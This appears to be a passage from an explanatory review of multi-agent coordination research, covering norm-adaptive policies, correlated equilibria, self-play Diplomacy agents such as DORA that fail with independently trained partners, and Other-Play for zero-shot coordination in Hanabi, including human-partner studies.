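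In the concert game, the tit-for-tat agents had no way to respond to a partner with a different idea of fairness, so each kept going to its own preferred concert. In the new Coin Game, they sometimes mistook the partner's attempt to share more equally for defection and punished it. The size of the problem in the experiments is somewhat uncertain, because Stastny and colleagues discarded runs that hadn't learned the intended outcome, and most LOLA runs in the new Coin Game had reached similar, fairly equal outcomes.

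Their remedy is a norm-adaptive policy. Each agent has a set of welfare functions it can accept and starts with one of them. If its partner seems to be following a different welfare function, the agent picks again at random from its own set. It punishes its partner only when the partner's behaviour fits none of the functions in that set. When two such agents played together, they failed to coordinate only if their sets had no welfare function in common.

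This remedy is meant for agents that have not played together before, and it helped even when only one of the two was adaptive. The drawback is that an agent that accepts either concert will end up at Stravinsky if its partner insists on it. The next table gives the approximate average payoffs for the concert game above, ignoring the early rounds when the agents are still adjusting.

| | Second agent accepts either concert | Second agent insists on Stravinsky |
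|---|---|---|
| **First agent accepts either concert** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **First agent insists on Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each side does best by insisting if the other is flexible and being flexible if the other insists. The developers choosing how flexible to make their agents therefore face the same kind of problem as the agents did, with two equilibria and each side preferring a different one.

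No policy can avoid this trade-off altogether. If a stranger's policy is part of an equilibrium, a player can't do better against it than by playing the other part, so the first player can never get more than 2 from a partner that always goes to Stravinsky. Accepting the 2 is sensible, but a developer who knows that the first agent will accept it has an incentive to build an agent that insists on Stravinsky. The experiments also assumed that the agents knew each other's payoffs, whereas people in real negotiations often have reasons to hide or misstate what an agreement is worth to them.

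### Shared signals and shared objectives

A coin toss that both players can see would settle some of these disputes. If the players' payoffs were 3 and 2 at one concert and 2 and 3 at the other, every impartial welfare function would recommend choosing between them with a fair coin. The players would then be in a correlated equilibrium, as drivers are at a traffic light. The programs would have to learn to follow the coin for this to work.

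Sampat found that ordinary training can fail to teach networks to use a mediator's private recommendations. Training minimised the networks' regret for not having switched to a single fixed action, and they learned to play the same action whatever the mediator recommended. Making the recommendation more prominent in the input or forcing the network to combine it with the payoffs didn't change this. Ignoring the recommendation and always going to one concert is a Nash equilibrium, so it leaves no regret of this kind for training to reduce.

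Sampat then changed the objective to measure, for each recommendation separately, how much a player would gain by disobeying it. Networks trained with this objective learned to follow recommendations in games they had not seen. Such agents could coordinate with strangers as long as both received signals from the same mediator and interpreted them the same way.

Lee, Lelli and colleagues (2026), in *Phi-Actor-Critic*, used a related measure called swap regret. This is how much a player would have gained by replacing each action with some chosen alternative every time it came up, for example by going to Bach whenever it had gone to Stravinsky. If every player's average swap regret approaches zero, the record of play approaches a correlated equilibrium. Many correlated equilibria can satisfy this condition, including poor ones, so their method also maximises the players' total payoff:

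$$\max_{\pi} \sum_i V_i(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad M_i(\pi) \le d \ \text{ for every player } i,$$

where $V_i$ is player $i$'s average payoff, $M_i$ is an estimate of that player's swap regret and $d$ is the amount the designer will tolerate. When a player's regret exceeds $d$, the training procedure gradually increases the penalty for it. Lee and colleagues report high total payoffs and competitive fairness in games that include Harvest, where players can exhaust a resource they share.

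The method trains all the players together, using a central network that receives everyone's observations and actions, so it suits a single developer who controls the whole group. Its objective is the utilitarian rule, but another developer could use the same method to maximise the lowest payoff instead. In the lopsided concert game, one developer's group would then learn to go to Bach and the other's to Stravinsky. Both groups would have no swap regret, but a pair with one player from each would earn 0.

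## What happened when Diplomacy agents learned without human games?

Diplomacy has seven players, each of whom often has more than $10^{20}$ possible actions on a turn, while the concert game has two players and four possible results. In both games, players who want to help each other must choose compatible actions. Researchers have trained Diplomacy agents with and without records of human games and then had them play together, which shows how well an agent that learned only from copies of itself plays with others.

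### The rules

Seven players control Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey from 1901 onwards. The map of Europe has 75 provinces, 34 of which are supply centres. Each player starts with three or four centres and one unit for each, and can build more units by capturing more centres. A player who controls 18 centres, a majority, wins. The surviving players can also agree to a draw.

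Each turn, players secretly write orders for all their units and then reveal them at the same time. There are no dice. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province, support another unit's hold or move, or help carry an army across water. All units are equally strong and a province has room for only one, so a unit can't push another out without support.

*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. France orders its army in Paris to Burgundy, and Germany orders its army in Munich there too. The two are equally strong, so neither gets in. If a French army in Marseilles supports the move from Paris, France has two units against one and takes Burgundy. But if Italy attacks Marseilles from Piedmont on the same turn, the attack cuts the support and neither army gets in.

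Players can also support each other's units, and they usually have to. According to the Wizards of the Coast rulebook, players need others' help to survive but must "eventually stand alone" to win.

A support order works only if it matches the move that the other unit is making. In a game described on Stack Exchange, an English fleet in the North Sea carried an English army from Yorkshire to Belgium. The French player had ordered support for the fleet's move to Belgium. The host counted the support, but the answer on the site was that it should have failed because the army had moved and the fleet had not.

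Suppose France has an army in Burgundy, Italy has one in Tyrolia, and both want to drive a German army out of Munich, which borders both provinces. Each can attack Munich or support the other's attack.

| | Italy attacks | Italy supports France |
|---|---|---|
| **France attacks** | Nobody gets in | France takes Munich |
| **France supports Italy** | Italy takes Munich | Nobody moves |

This is much like the drivers' problem at a crossing, where one must go and the other must stop. It also resembles the concert game, since each ally would probably prefer to take Munich itself.

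In the original game, players can settle such questions by talking before each turn, which they call "press". The no-press version forbids this. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes how players signal through their orders instead, for example by ordering units to convoy to Switzerland to propose a draw. Some websites accept impossible orders, which players can use as messages.

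Diplomacy players find it harder to help each other when they can't communicate. Paquette and colleagues measured how often people supported another player's unit and how often the supported attack or defence would have failed without that help. In no-press games, where players can't send messages, 14.7% of support orders were for another player's unit, and 7.7% of those were decisive. In games with private messages, 14.4% were for another player's unit, and 23.6% of those were decisive. Players in no-press games may have meant some of the ineffective supports only as signals, so failed coordination may not explain the whole gap.

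### Scoring

A player who wins outright scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. For draws, most of the experiments below use sum-of-squares scoring. If player $i$ controls $C_i$ centres at the end, that player's score is

$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}.$$

Suppose three players survive with 16, 10 and 8 centres. The squares are 256, 100 and 64, so the players score 61%, 24% and 15%. Squaring rewards a large position, so a player close to winning gets most of the point.

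The seven players' scores always add up to 1, so equally good players average one seventh each, or 14.3%. In the usual test, one copy of an agent plays against six copies of another, with countries assigned at random. If the lone agent averages 14.3%, it has done as well as the others.

### Agents that learned from people

Paquette and colleagues trained a neural network called DipNet on more than 150,000 games to predict human players' orders. DipNet easily beat the earlier programs, which followed handwritten rules.

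They then continued its training by self-play. The new version was about as strong by their ratings, but it cooperated differently. The share of its support orders that went to other players' units rose from 7.4% to 9.1%, but the share of those supports that made a difference fell from 10.2% to 5.3%. Helpful supports for other players therefore fell by about a third as a share of all support orders.

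Self-play weakened a cooperative habit the agent had learned from people, but this drift did not lower its score. In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020), one copy of the self-play version averaged 18.9% against six original DipNets, while one original DipNet averaged 6.7% against six copies of the self-play version.

Gray and colleagues built SearchBot, a much stronger agent. It starts from a network that imitates players with above-average ratings. On each turn, SearchBot uses this network to find the most likely actions for every player, then looks for an equilibrium among them, assuming that everyone will play like the network after that turn. It then plays its own part of the equilibrium.

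SearchBot averaged a score of 26.6% in 116 anonymous games against people on a Diplomacy website, with a standard error of 3.2 points, and ranked 17th among the site's 901 no-press players. SearchBot and DipNet are useful comparisons because both learned their basic expectations about other players from human games.

### How DORA learns

Bakhtin and colleagues introduced DORA (Double Oracle Reinforcement learning for Action exploration) in a 2021 paper to find out whether an agent could learn Diplomacy without any human games. One of DORA's two neural networks proposes actions, and the other estimates each player's final score from a given position.

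1. **Propose.** For each player, the program draws 250 actions from the proposal network and keeps up to 50 of the likeliest.

2. **Solve one turn.** The program treats the current turn as a complete game in which players can choose only these candidates. The payoffs are the value network's estimates for the positions that would result. It looks for an equilibrium by regret matching, a no-regret method that runs through 256 imaginary rounds of the turn. If $R(a)$ is how much more a player would have earned over the previous rounds by always choosing action $a$, the player next chooses $a$ with probability

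$$\sigma(a) = \frac{\max(0, R(a))}{\sum_b \max(0, R(b))}.$$

Regrets of 3, 1 and $-2$, for example, give probabilities of 3/4, 1/4 and 0. If no regret is positive, all actions are equally likely.

3. **Look for something better.** The best action may not be among the candidates. The program therefore takes a likely action, picks a random place on the map, and changes the orders of that player's units nearby. It makes 1,000 such variations and finds the one that does best against the other players' current policies. If this would raise the player's expected score by more than 0.04, the program adds it to the candidates and solves the turn again. It repeats this up to six times. This is the "double oracle" part of the name.

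4. **Play and learn.** All players usually follow the resulting policies, but with a small probability they try a random candidate. Training then moves the proposal network towards the policies and the value network towards the average value of the positions they lead to:

$$V(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)V(s) + \alpha\Big(r(s) + \gamma \sum_a \sigma(a)\,V(f(s,a))\Big).$$

$s$ is the current position, $a$ is a combination of all players' actions, $\sigma(a)$ is its probability, and $f(s,a)$ is the position it leads to. $r(s)$ is the score awarded at $s$, $\gamma$ discounts later scores, and $\alpha$ sets how far each update moves the estimate.

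AlphaZero's value network learned from the final results of games, whereas DORA's learned mainly from its own estimates one turn ahead. Both networks estimate how a game will turn out if everyone plays as the program does.

The third step addressed a weakness in an earlier version of the agent. In one game, that version had an army next to its opponent's supply centres and rated its position highly. Two of the opponent's more than four million possible actions would have destroyed the army, but the agent had considered neither. Human players found them quickly. After training with the double-oracle step, DORA's proposal network learned to propose the missing attack.

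### The two-player version

Bakhtin and colleagues first trained DORA on France vs. Austria, a popular version of Diplomacy with the same map and rules but only two players. It is a useful control because it keeps most of the full game's difficulties, including secret orders and huge numbers of actions. They proved that, with two players, an idealised form of DORA's procedure that considers every legal action and keeps a separate estimate for each position converges to the minimax value of every position.

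Five leading players of this version, including the top-ranked one, played DORA in 26 counted games after practicing against it as much as they liked. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side, for 87% overall.

Some of this was luck. Suppose an agent chooses one action 60% of the time and another 40%, and that against the opponent's move these actions are worth 2 and $-3$. Its policy is then worth 0 on average. If it chooses the first action, it is lucky by 2, and the researchers can subtract that. After they made this correction on every turn, using DORA's own value estimates, DORA's average was 78%.

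DORA was still far from an exact equilibrium. Bakhtin and colleagues trained an exploiter by continuing DORA's training against a fixed copy of DORA, and the exploiter won 90.5% of games. When DORA also ran the double-oracle search during play, the exploiter won 85.8%. Exploiting DORA is easier for such a program than for a human, because the program can practise endlessly against one policy and doesn't need to be hard to exploit itself.

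Self-play without human games could handle Diplomacy's enormous number of actions, and a rough equilibrium was good enough to beat the best human players.

### Seven players

Training for the full seven-player game took more computation than training for the two-player version. Games last four to five times as long, and 50 candidate actions per player would give about 780 billion combinations, compared with 2,500 for two players. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore estimated many payoffs from samples, used smaller networks, and left out the double-oracle search during the first part of training.

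The researchers trained a second agent, starting from networks trained on human games. During its training, the candidate actions always came from the human imitation network, and they stopped the training early. The table gives the average score of one copy of the row agent playing with six copies of the column agent. Standard errors are at most 2.6 percentage points.

| One copy of | With six DipNets | With six SearchBots | With six DORAs | With six human-started agents |
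|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DipNet** | – | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| **SearchBot** | 49.4% | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| **DORA** | 22.8% | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| **Human-started agent** | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

DORA performed roughly average with human-like agents, scoring above an equal share among DipNets and somewhat below it among SearchBots. A lone DORA scored 11.0% against six SearchBots, which averaged 14.8% each. In a later tournament with people, a retrained DORA averaged 13%, while agents anchored to human play did much better.

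DORA's result is still disappointing for a method that had beaten the best players of the two-player version. SearchBot, which learned from human games, scored more than twice as high as DORA among DipNets. An updated imitation network without search scored 23.4% there, about the same as DORA.

The human-like agents did very badly in the reverse setup, where one of them played against six DORAs. SearchBot scored 1.1%, so the DORAs averaged 16.5% each. Even the human-started agent, which scored 36.3% against SearchBots, scored only 3.2%.

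Bakhtin and colleagues also trained DORA a second time from a different random start. One copy of the first DORA scored 7.5% against six copies of the second, and one copy of the second scored 3.2% against six of the first. With standard errors of 1.0 and 0.7 points, both scores were too far below an equal share of 14.3% for chance to explain.

### Was DORA just weak?

A weak agent would also score badly among strong ones. But if one run of DORA were weaker than the other, the stronger run should do well against six copies of the weaker one.

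To make this precise, suppose every agent has a single strength $w$ and wins a share of the points in proportion to it. Bakhtin and colleagues used this assumption for the player ratings in their 2022 paper. One copy of agent A then scores, among six copies of agent B,

$$\frac{w_A}{w_A + 6w_B}.$$

This is below one seventh only if A is weaker than B, in which case B must score above one seventh among six copies of A. The first DORA's 7.5% would mean that it was about half as strong as the second. The second should then have scored about 25% in the reverse test, but it scored 3.2%.

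SearchBot and DORA show the same pattern. A lone DORA scored 11.0% among SearchBots, and a lone SearchBot scored 1.1% among DORAs. If DORA had scored low only because it was slightly weaker, SearchBot should have scored about 18%. A difference in strength can explain the results for SearchBot and DipNet, where a lone SearchBot scored 49.4% among DipNets and a lone DipNet scored 0.8% among SearchBots.

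Any outsider may do badly against six copies of a good agent, since the copies are adapted to each other. This has some support from games that Gray and colleagues arranged between the top two finishers at the 2017 world championship and SearchBot. Each played against six SearchBots at a time, and the two averaged only 5.7% over 35 games. A score of 11.0% against six SearchBots is therefore not bad.

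But outsiders don't always do badly. Bakhtin and colleagues retrained SearchBot with a different type of network, and a lone copy scored 13.9% among six of the originals. Anthony and colleagues trained agents by self-play from a human starting point and kept drawing some of the candidate actions from the original imitation network. For each of their three training methods, agents from separate runs averaged between 12.7% and 14.4% when they played each other. These runs shared a starting point in human play, whereas the two DORAs shared only the rules and the training method.

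Support orders could plausibly explain the difference. In the attack on Munich, one run may learn that France attacks and Italy supports, and the other the reverse, like the two runs of the driving game. A lone agent that follows a different rule from its neighbours will fail to help them and may appear hostile. When it plays with six copies of the other agent, it misses out on cooperation, while each copy still has five partners that follow the same rule.

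### Was DORA undertrained?

More training helped an agent that started from scratch. It scored 3.5% among SearchBots after 300,000 updates without the double-oracle search, and 8.0% after another 60,000 updates with it. DORA had 600,000 updates, and these results don't show that it had stopped improving. Its networks were also smaller than those for the two-player version, so some of its weakness could have come from a lack of computing power.

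For the agent that started from human play, however, more self-play made things worse.

| Training updates | Score with six DipNets | Score with six SearchBots |
|---|---|---|
| **50,000** | 45.6% | 36.3% |
| **100,000** | 41.4% | 34.3% |
| **300,000** | 35.9% | 28.4% |

This agent still took its candidate actions from the human imitation network during training. When Bakhtin and colleagues let self-play change the candidates too, the score among SearchBots was only 20.5% after 100,000 updates and 18.6% after 300,000. Scores fell as the agent moved away from its human starting point, and fell further when self-play could also change the candidates. They should have risen if self-play were just making the agent better at Diplomacy in general.

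Extra training can make an agent more skilful and also less suited to the people or agents it will meet. DORA began with almost no skill, so its gain in skill could easily outweigh any loss of compatibility, while the agent that started from human play had much more compatibility to lose.

Expert comments also suggest that DORA had both problems. For the 2022 paper, three strong players reviewed games by a retrained DORA without knowing which agent they were watching. One said it made easily avoidable blunders even when it wasn't working with anyone. Another noticed that it misjudged what people were likely to do and, as Turkey, kept expecting Russia not to attack.

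### Had the agents reached different equilibria?

The tests of one agent against six copies of another are also a limited check for equilibrium, because they show whether one player could gain by switching policy. Replacing one of seven DORAs with DipNet, SearchBot, the human-started agent or the other DORA lowers that player's score from 14.3% to 3.2% or less. Against six human-started agents, none of the three alternatives tried scores more than 2.2%. Seven SearchBots are not in equilibrium, because a player who switches to the human-started agent scores 36.3%.

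But these are only a handful of alternatives, and Bakhtin and colleagues didn't train any agent specifically to beat seven-player DORA. An exploiter beat two-player DORA easily, and Anthony and colleagues found exploiters that scored up to 48% against six copies of their own agents, so seven-player DORA probably wasn't at an exact equilibrium. The results show more directly that the two runs had learned incompatible ways of playing, each of which worked well when all the players were copies of the same agent.

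Another possible explanation is that each DORA was bad at handling positions it hadn't seen in training. A stranger's moves may lead to such positions, where the value network's estimates are unreliable, so an agent could do badly with strangers even if its conventions weren't the cause. DORA handled unfamiliar opponents in the two-player version, which is some evidence against this explanation, but there it had larger networks and a much simpler game to learn.

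The search on each turn seems less likely to have caused the problem. Gray and colleagues tested what happens when players use SearchBot's networks to compute equilibria separately for the same turn. The average of two such results was about as close to equilibrium as each result alone, so the separate computations were compatible. But they all used the same imitation network, whereas two DORAs have different networks, which propose different actions and assign different values to the resulting positions.

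Researchers could estimate how much of the failure comes from mismatched cooperation by counting the support orders that fail when two runs of DORA play together, much as Paquette and colleagues counted useful supports in human games. They could also vary the number of copies from each run. If the problem is coordination, adding a second copy from the same run should help a lone DORA much more than the second copy's share of the points would suggest. Bakhtin and colleagues report neither measurement, and they compare only two separate runs of DORA.

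## Why do Hanabi agents fail with partners they did not train with?

Researchers can study mismatched conventions more closely in Hanabi than in Diplomacy. Players of this cooperative card game can tell each other very little, so a good score depends on how they interpret each hint. Games are quick to simulate, so researchers can train many agents separately, test them in every pairing and record how each responds to a hint.

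### The rules

*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the game as a test for AI. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, each with three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team builds one stack per colour, from 1 to 5, and scores a point for every card on a stack, so the maximum is 25. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing outwards, so they see their partner's cards but not their own.

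On each turn a player does one of three things:

- Give a hint. The player names a colour or a rank and points out all the partner's cards that match it. This costs one of the team's eight hint tokens.
- Discard a card, which wins back a token.
- Play a card. If it is the next card its stack needs, it goes on the stack. If not, the team loses the card and one of its three lives.

The game ends when all the stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when each player has taken one more turn after the deck runs out. A team that loses all its lives scores 0 under the published rules, though many researchers let it keep the points it had.

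Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game. That is too few to specify the colour and rank of all 25 cards the team wants to play, so hints have to convey more than their literal meaning. Suppose the red stack is empty and a player hints that a single card in their partner's hand is red. The partner is told only the colour, but can consider why the player used a hint on that card and conclude that it is probably the red 1.

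People can carry this reasoning through several steps. Suppose three people are playing, the white stack needs a 2 and the red stack needs a 1. The first player tells the third, "You have a 2." The card is actually the red 2, but the third player will take it for the white one and try to play it. The second player moves before the third and can foresee the mistake. The hint makes sense only if the second player is holding the red 1 and plays it now, so that both cards get played for one hint token. The second player can't deduce which of their cards is the red 1, but players usually follow the convention that it is the newest one.

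### How a hint acquires an arbitrary meaning

A stranger could work out what "red" meant in the first example, but nothing in self-play favours meanings of that kind. Suppose that early in training a program happens to play its second card slightly more often after a hint about the fifth colour. Giving that hint then helps whenever the partner's second card is playable, whatever its colour. The program gives the hint more often in those situations, which makes playing the second card a better response to it, and this cycle continues until the habit is fixed.

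Hu and colleagues found two separately trained agents with conflicting habits. One hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but the other took that hint to mean "play your second card". When they play together, the second agent therefore plays a card that the first did not mean it to play, and the team may well lose a life. Losing three lives ends the game.

Hanabi's rules treat all five colours alike, so the colours can be rearranged in $5! = 120$ ways without changing the game. A convention that gives each colour its own meaning therefore has 119 equally good counterparts, and only chance determines which of the 120 a training run reaches.

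Bard and colleagues trained 50 agents separately on the two-player game and paired the ten best with each other. Each of the ten averaged at least 20 points with a copy of itself, but scores fell sharply when they played together, and some agents scored almost nothing with any of the others. The researchers also paired their agents with SmartBot, a program with handwritten rules written on the assumption that its partner follows them too. SmartBot crashed every time because the agents made moves its rules did not allow for.

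A different learning method, Rainbow, produced nearly the same strategy in every run. Rainbow agents remembered only the last action, and Bard and colleagues suspect that this left them fewer strategies to choose from. Rainbow agents scored 20.64 with their own copies, while the best of the other agents scored 22.73. So self-play doesn't always produce incompatible conventions in Hanabi, but it seems more likely to when the agents can form more elaborate ones.

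Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, measured how much the mismatch matters by training 30 agents with three methods and testing all 900 pairings. For each pairing, they estimated how often the new partner would have chosen the same action as the agent's training partner in the same situation. Scores rose almost linearly with this measure, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.91. This is consistent with conventions being the problem, but a partner who acts differently also leads the agent into positions it has never seen. The correlation therefore can't show whether scores fall because the agent misreads hints or because it lacks experience with those positions.

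### The lever game

Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with an unfamiliar partner without practising together or agreeing on a plan beforehand. Hu and colleagues illustrate it with a game far simpler than Hanabi. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, both receive its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers have a reward of 1 and the tenth has a reward of 0.9.

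Self-play learns to pull one of the nine levers that give a reward of 1, rather than the tenth, which gives 0.9. Chance determines which of the nine it learns, so two programs from separate runs match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. They would have earned 0.9 if both had pulled the tenth lever. Self-play never settles on that lever, although it is the only one that separately trained programs could coordinate on without shared names for the levers.

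Pulling it makes sense only if the partner might do so too. Suppose the partner pulls it with probability $q$ and otherwise picks one of the nine at random. The tenth lever is the better choice if

$$0.9q > \frac{1-q}{9}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad q > \frac{1}{9.1} \approx 0.11.$$

In the stag hunt, a hunter had to be 75% sure of the partner, but here an 11% chance that the partner picks the tenth lever is enough to make it the best choice. The tenth lever stands out, as Grand Central Station did for Schelling's travellers, but only because of its payoff, so a program can find it from the rules.

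Practice with a wide variety of self-play partners wouldn't reveal it. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that those partners would all pull levers worth 1, and the best response to them is to pull one of those levers too.

### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues turned this example into a training method called Other-Play. It starts from the game's symmetries. A symmetry $\phi$ is a relabelling of states, actions and observations that leaves the rules and payoffs as they were. Write $\Phi$ for the set of all the symmetries the designer supplies, and $\phi(\pi)$ for the policy $\pi$ after relabelling. If $\phi$ swaps levers 3 and 7, it turns "pull lever 3" into "pull lever 7". Self-play maximises $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$, the average score of two policies from the same training. Other-Play maximises their average score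 when a random symmetry has relabelled the partner:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{|\Phi|}\sum_{\phi \in \Phi} J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)),$$

where $|\Phi|$ is the number of symmetries.

In the lever game, the symmetries are all the ways of rearranging the nine equal levers. If both players' policy is to pull lever 3, the random relabelling moves the partner to any of the nine with equal probability, so the policy is worth only 1/9. No symmetry can move the tenth lever, because no other lever pays 0.9, so pulling that one is still worth 0.9. If both players pull the tenth lever with probability $p$, the objective is

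$$0.9p^2 + \frac{(1-p)^2}{9},$$

which is highest at $p = 1$. In 30 training runs, Other-Play agents learned to pull the tenth lever and earned 0.9 both with their training partners and with strangers.

For Hanabi, Hu and colleagues used the 120 rearrangements of the colours. Training works as follows.

1. At the start of each game, the program draws a random rearrangement of the colours for each player separately.
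2. Each player sees all cards and hints through its own rearrangement, so a card that looks red to one player may look green to the other.
3. When a player hints "red", the program points out the cards that look red to that player. The partner sees the same cards pointed out, under whatever colour they have in its own rearrangement.
4. The program learns from the result exactly as it would in self-play.

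Now suppose one player tries to use "blue" to mean "play your first card". The hint will look blue to the partner only one time in five, so the convention stops working. The partner can still rely on which cards the hint points out. Hints about rank also keep their meaning, because the ranks are not interchangeable under the rules, which require a 1 to be played before a 2.

Shuffling the colours doesn't rule out conventions that treat them all the same. In one Other-Play agent, every colour hint meant "play your fifth card". A human partner would find this as confusing as a convention that gave each colour its own meaning.

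### Is it the best rule for everyone to use?

Hu and colleagues also argue that Other-Play is the best learning rule for designers to agree on. They imagine several companies building self-driving cars that will meet in unfamiliar traffic situations. The companies can agree on how to train their cars, but not on the policies that training produces.

The argument uses two facts about symmetries. Relabelling both players in the same way never changes their score. And if you apply a random symmetry and then a fixed one, the result is still random, just as a shuffled deck is still shuffled after someone cuts it. Therefore, with $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over random symmetries,

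$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{\phi_2} J(\pi^1, \phi_2(\pi^2)) &= \mathbb{E}_{\phi_1,\phi_2} J(\phi_1(\pi^1), \phi_1(\phi_2(\pi^2))) \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{\phi_1,\phi_2} J(\phi_1(\pi^1), \phi_2(\pi^2)).
\end{aligned}$$

The first step relabels both players by $\phi_1$. The second replaces $\phi_1$ applied after $\phi_2$ with a single random symmetry. Other-Play maximises the left side, and the last expression is the average score of two players whose policies are each relabelled independently at random.

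The next step assumes that labels carry no information. If nothing distinguishes lever 3 from lever 7, a learning rule must be as likely to produce "pull lever 3" as "pull lever 7". Two companies that use the same rule will therefore get independently relabelled versions of some policy, and the equation gives their average score. Other-Play chooses the policy that maximizes this score, so no other common rule can do better. Hu and colleagues add that if one company uses Other-Play, the other can't gain by using a different rule.

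Treutlein and colleagues found a gap in the proof. It assumes that Other-Play has only one best answer, apart from relabelling, and some games have several. Their counterexample has two levers and two rounds. The players each get 1 if they match and $-1$ if they don't, and after the first round each sees what the other pulled. In the first round they can only guess, which averages 0. If they happened to match, they can be sure of matching again, either by both repeating their choice or by both switching. If they missed, they guess again. Both plans are worth

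$$0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0 = 0.5,$$

and both are optimal under Other-Play. But a player who repeats and a player who switches will always miss after a match, so together they average $-0.5$. In the experiments Other-Play learned both plans equally well. If half of all runs learn each plan, strangers average 0, which they could have had by pulling levers at random.

Treutlein and colleagues repaired the proof by adding a tie-breaking rule. Each company trains multiple policies, scores them with the same arbitrary function and keeps the one that scores highest. With up to 32 policies to choose from, agents from separate runs came close to the best possible result. The researchers consider this solution unsatisfactory because companies that share an arbitrary function have agreed on a convention in advance, which zero-shot coordination was supposed to exclude. They would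 prefer a setting in which companies share general ideas but no code, parameters or random seeds, though they admit that nobody has precisely defined the difference between an idea and an implementation detail.

### Results among agents

Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play on top of SAD, a leading self-play method for Hanabi. They also tried an auxiliary task in which the network predicts whether each of its own cards is playable, safe to discard or unknown. For each of the four combinations, with or without Other-Play and with or without the auxiliary task, they trained 12 agents, three for each of four network designs, and had every pairing play 10,000 games.

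| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SAD** | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| **SAD with Other-Play** | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| **SAD with the auxiliary task** | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| **SAD with both** | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

The self-play scores are nearly identical, so they don't indicate how well an agent will play with a partner it did not train with. Other-Play raised the cross-play score by almost 13 points without lowering the self-play score.

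The auxiliary task alone did even better, although it has nothing to do with symmetry. Hu and colleagues think it encourages agents to act on what they actually know about their cards. Adding Other-Play to the task gains another 4.4 points, or only 1.4 without the worst agent in each group. But the task was designed for Hanabi, while Other-Play can work in any game whose symmetries the designer can list.

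Other-Play without the auxiliary task still left a gap of more than 8 points between self-play and cross-play. Agents with the simplest network design cooperated almost perfectly, but differences between strategies appeared as the networks became more complex. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that part of the gap may come from the flaw in the method, because different runs can find different optimal strategies. If so, better training wouldn't close that part of the gap.

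These numbers depend heavily on the training set-up. The SAD agents that Yu and colleagues trained averaged 14.12 in cross-play, far above the 2.52 for Hu and colleagues' agents, and adding Other-Play lowered the average to 11.35. Other-Play also lowered the averages for the two other methods Yu and colleagues tried. Their ten agents per method differed only in their random seeds, whereas Hu and colleagues also varied the network design. This may explain some of the difference in scores without Other-Play, but it doesn't explain why Other-Play helped Hu and colleagues' agents and not Yu and colleagues'.

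### Results with people

Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent, without knowing anything about either. Two different people played each deck, one with each agent.

The teams averaged 15.75 with the Other-Play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot. The Other-Play bot did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three. Teams lost all their lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play bot and 85% with the self-play bot.

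These averages include the points teams had when they lost their last life. The published rules score those games as zero, which would make the gap proportionally larger. Only three games with the self-play bot would have counted, so its average could have been at most 3.75. The Other-Play bot's average would have been at least 4.95, even if all nine of its lost games had ended at 24 points.

For this test, Hu and colleagues picked a published self-play agent that averaged 20.99 in cross-play with other agents from the same method and network design, not one of the agents that averaged 2.52. With people, it scored less than half of 20.99. So a good cross-play score between runs of one method is weak evidence that an agent can play with humans.

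Another of their experiments suggests a reason. They trained two separate populations of four agents. The agents scored about 23.5 on average with partners from their own population and 20 with partners from the other. The two populations used colour hints in very different ways, but could still play together because they seldom gave them. A person who did give a colour hint could not have known how the agent would respond.

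### What people thought of their partners

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) asked whether people also liked playing with the Other-Play bot. Each of 29 participants played three games with it and three with SmartBot, without being told which was which. The researchers expected the Other-Play bot to get higher scores and ratings, since its designers had trained it to work with strangers.

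The scores did not differ significantly, but the participants clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, found it easier to understand and considered it the better player. They had a preference on every question that compared the bots directly, eight in all, except the one on mental workload. Some participants found the Other-Play bot undemanding because they had given up on it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

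Participants who had done well with the Other-Play bot also preferred SmartBot. The three who reached 24 points with the Other-Play bot, the highest score anyone got with it, all chose the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored a total of 70 over three games with the Other-Play bot and 35 with SmartBot.

The dislike of the Other-Play bot came mainly from experienced players. Novices rated the two bots about equally, and both groups rated SmartBot about the same. This fits with experienced players often agreeing on conventions before a game and discussing them afterwards. SmartBot follows some common human conventions. Other-Play is designed for a partner who has no conventions and has also trained to play with strangers, so it can't use the conventions human players already share.

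*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual test leaves out the important case of players who have agreed on conventions but never practised together. In its experiments, language models given a written set of human conventions wrote programs that played better with a bot following those conventions than earlier zero-shot methods did.

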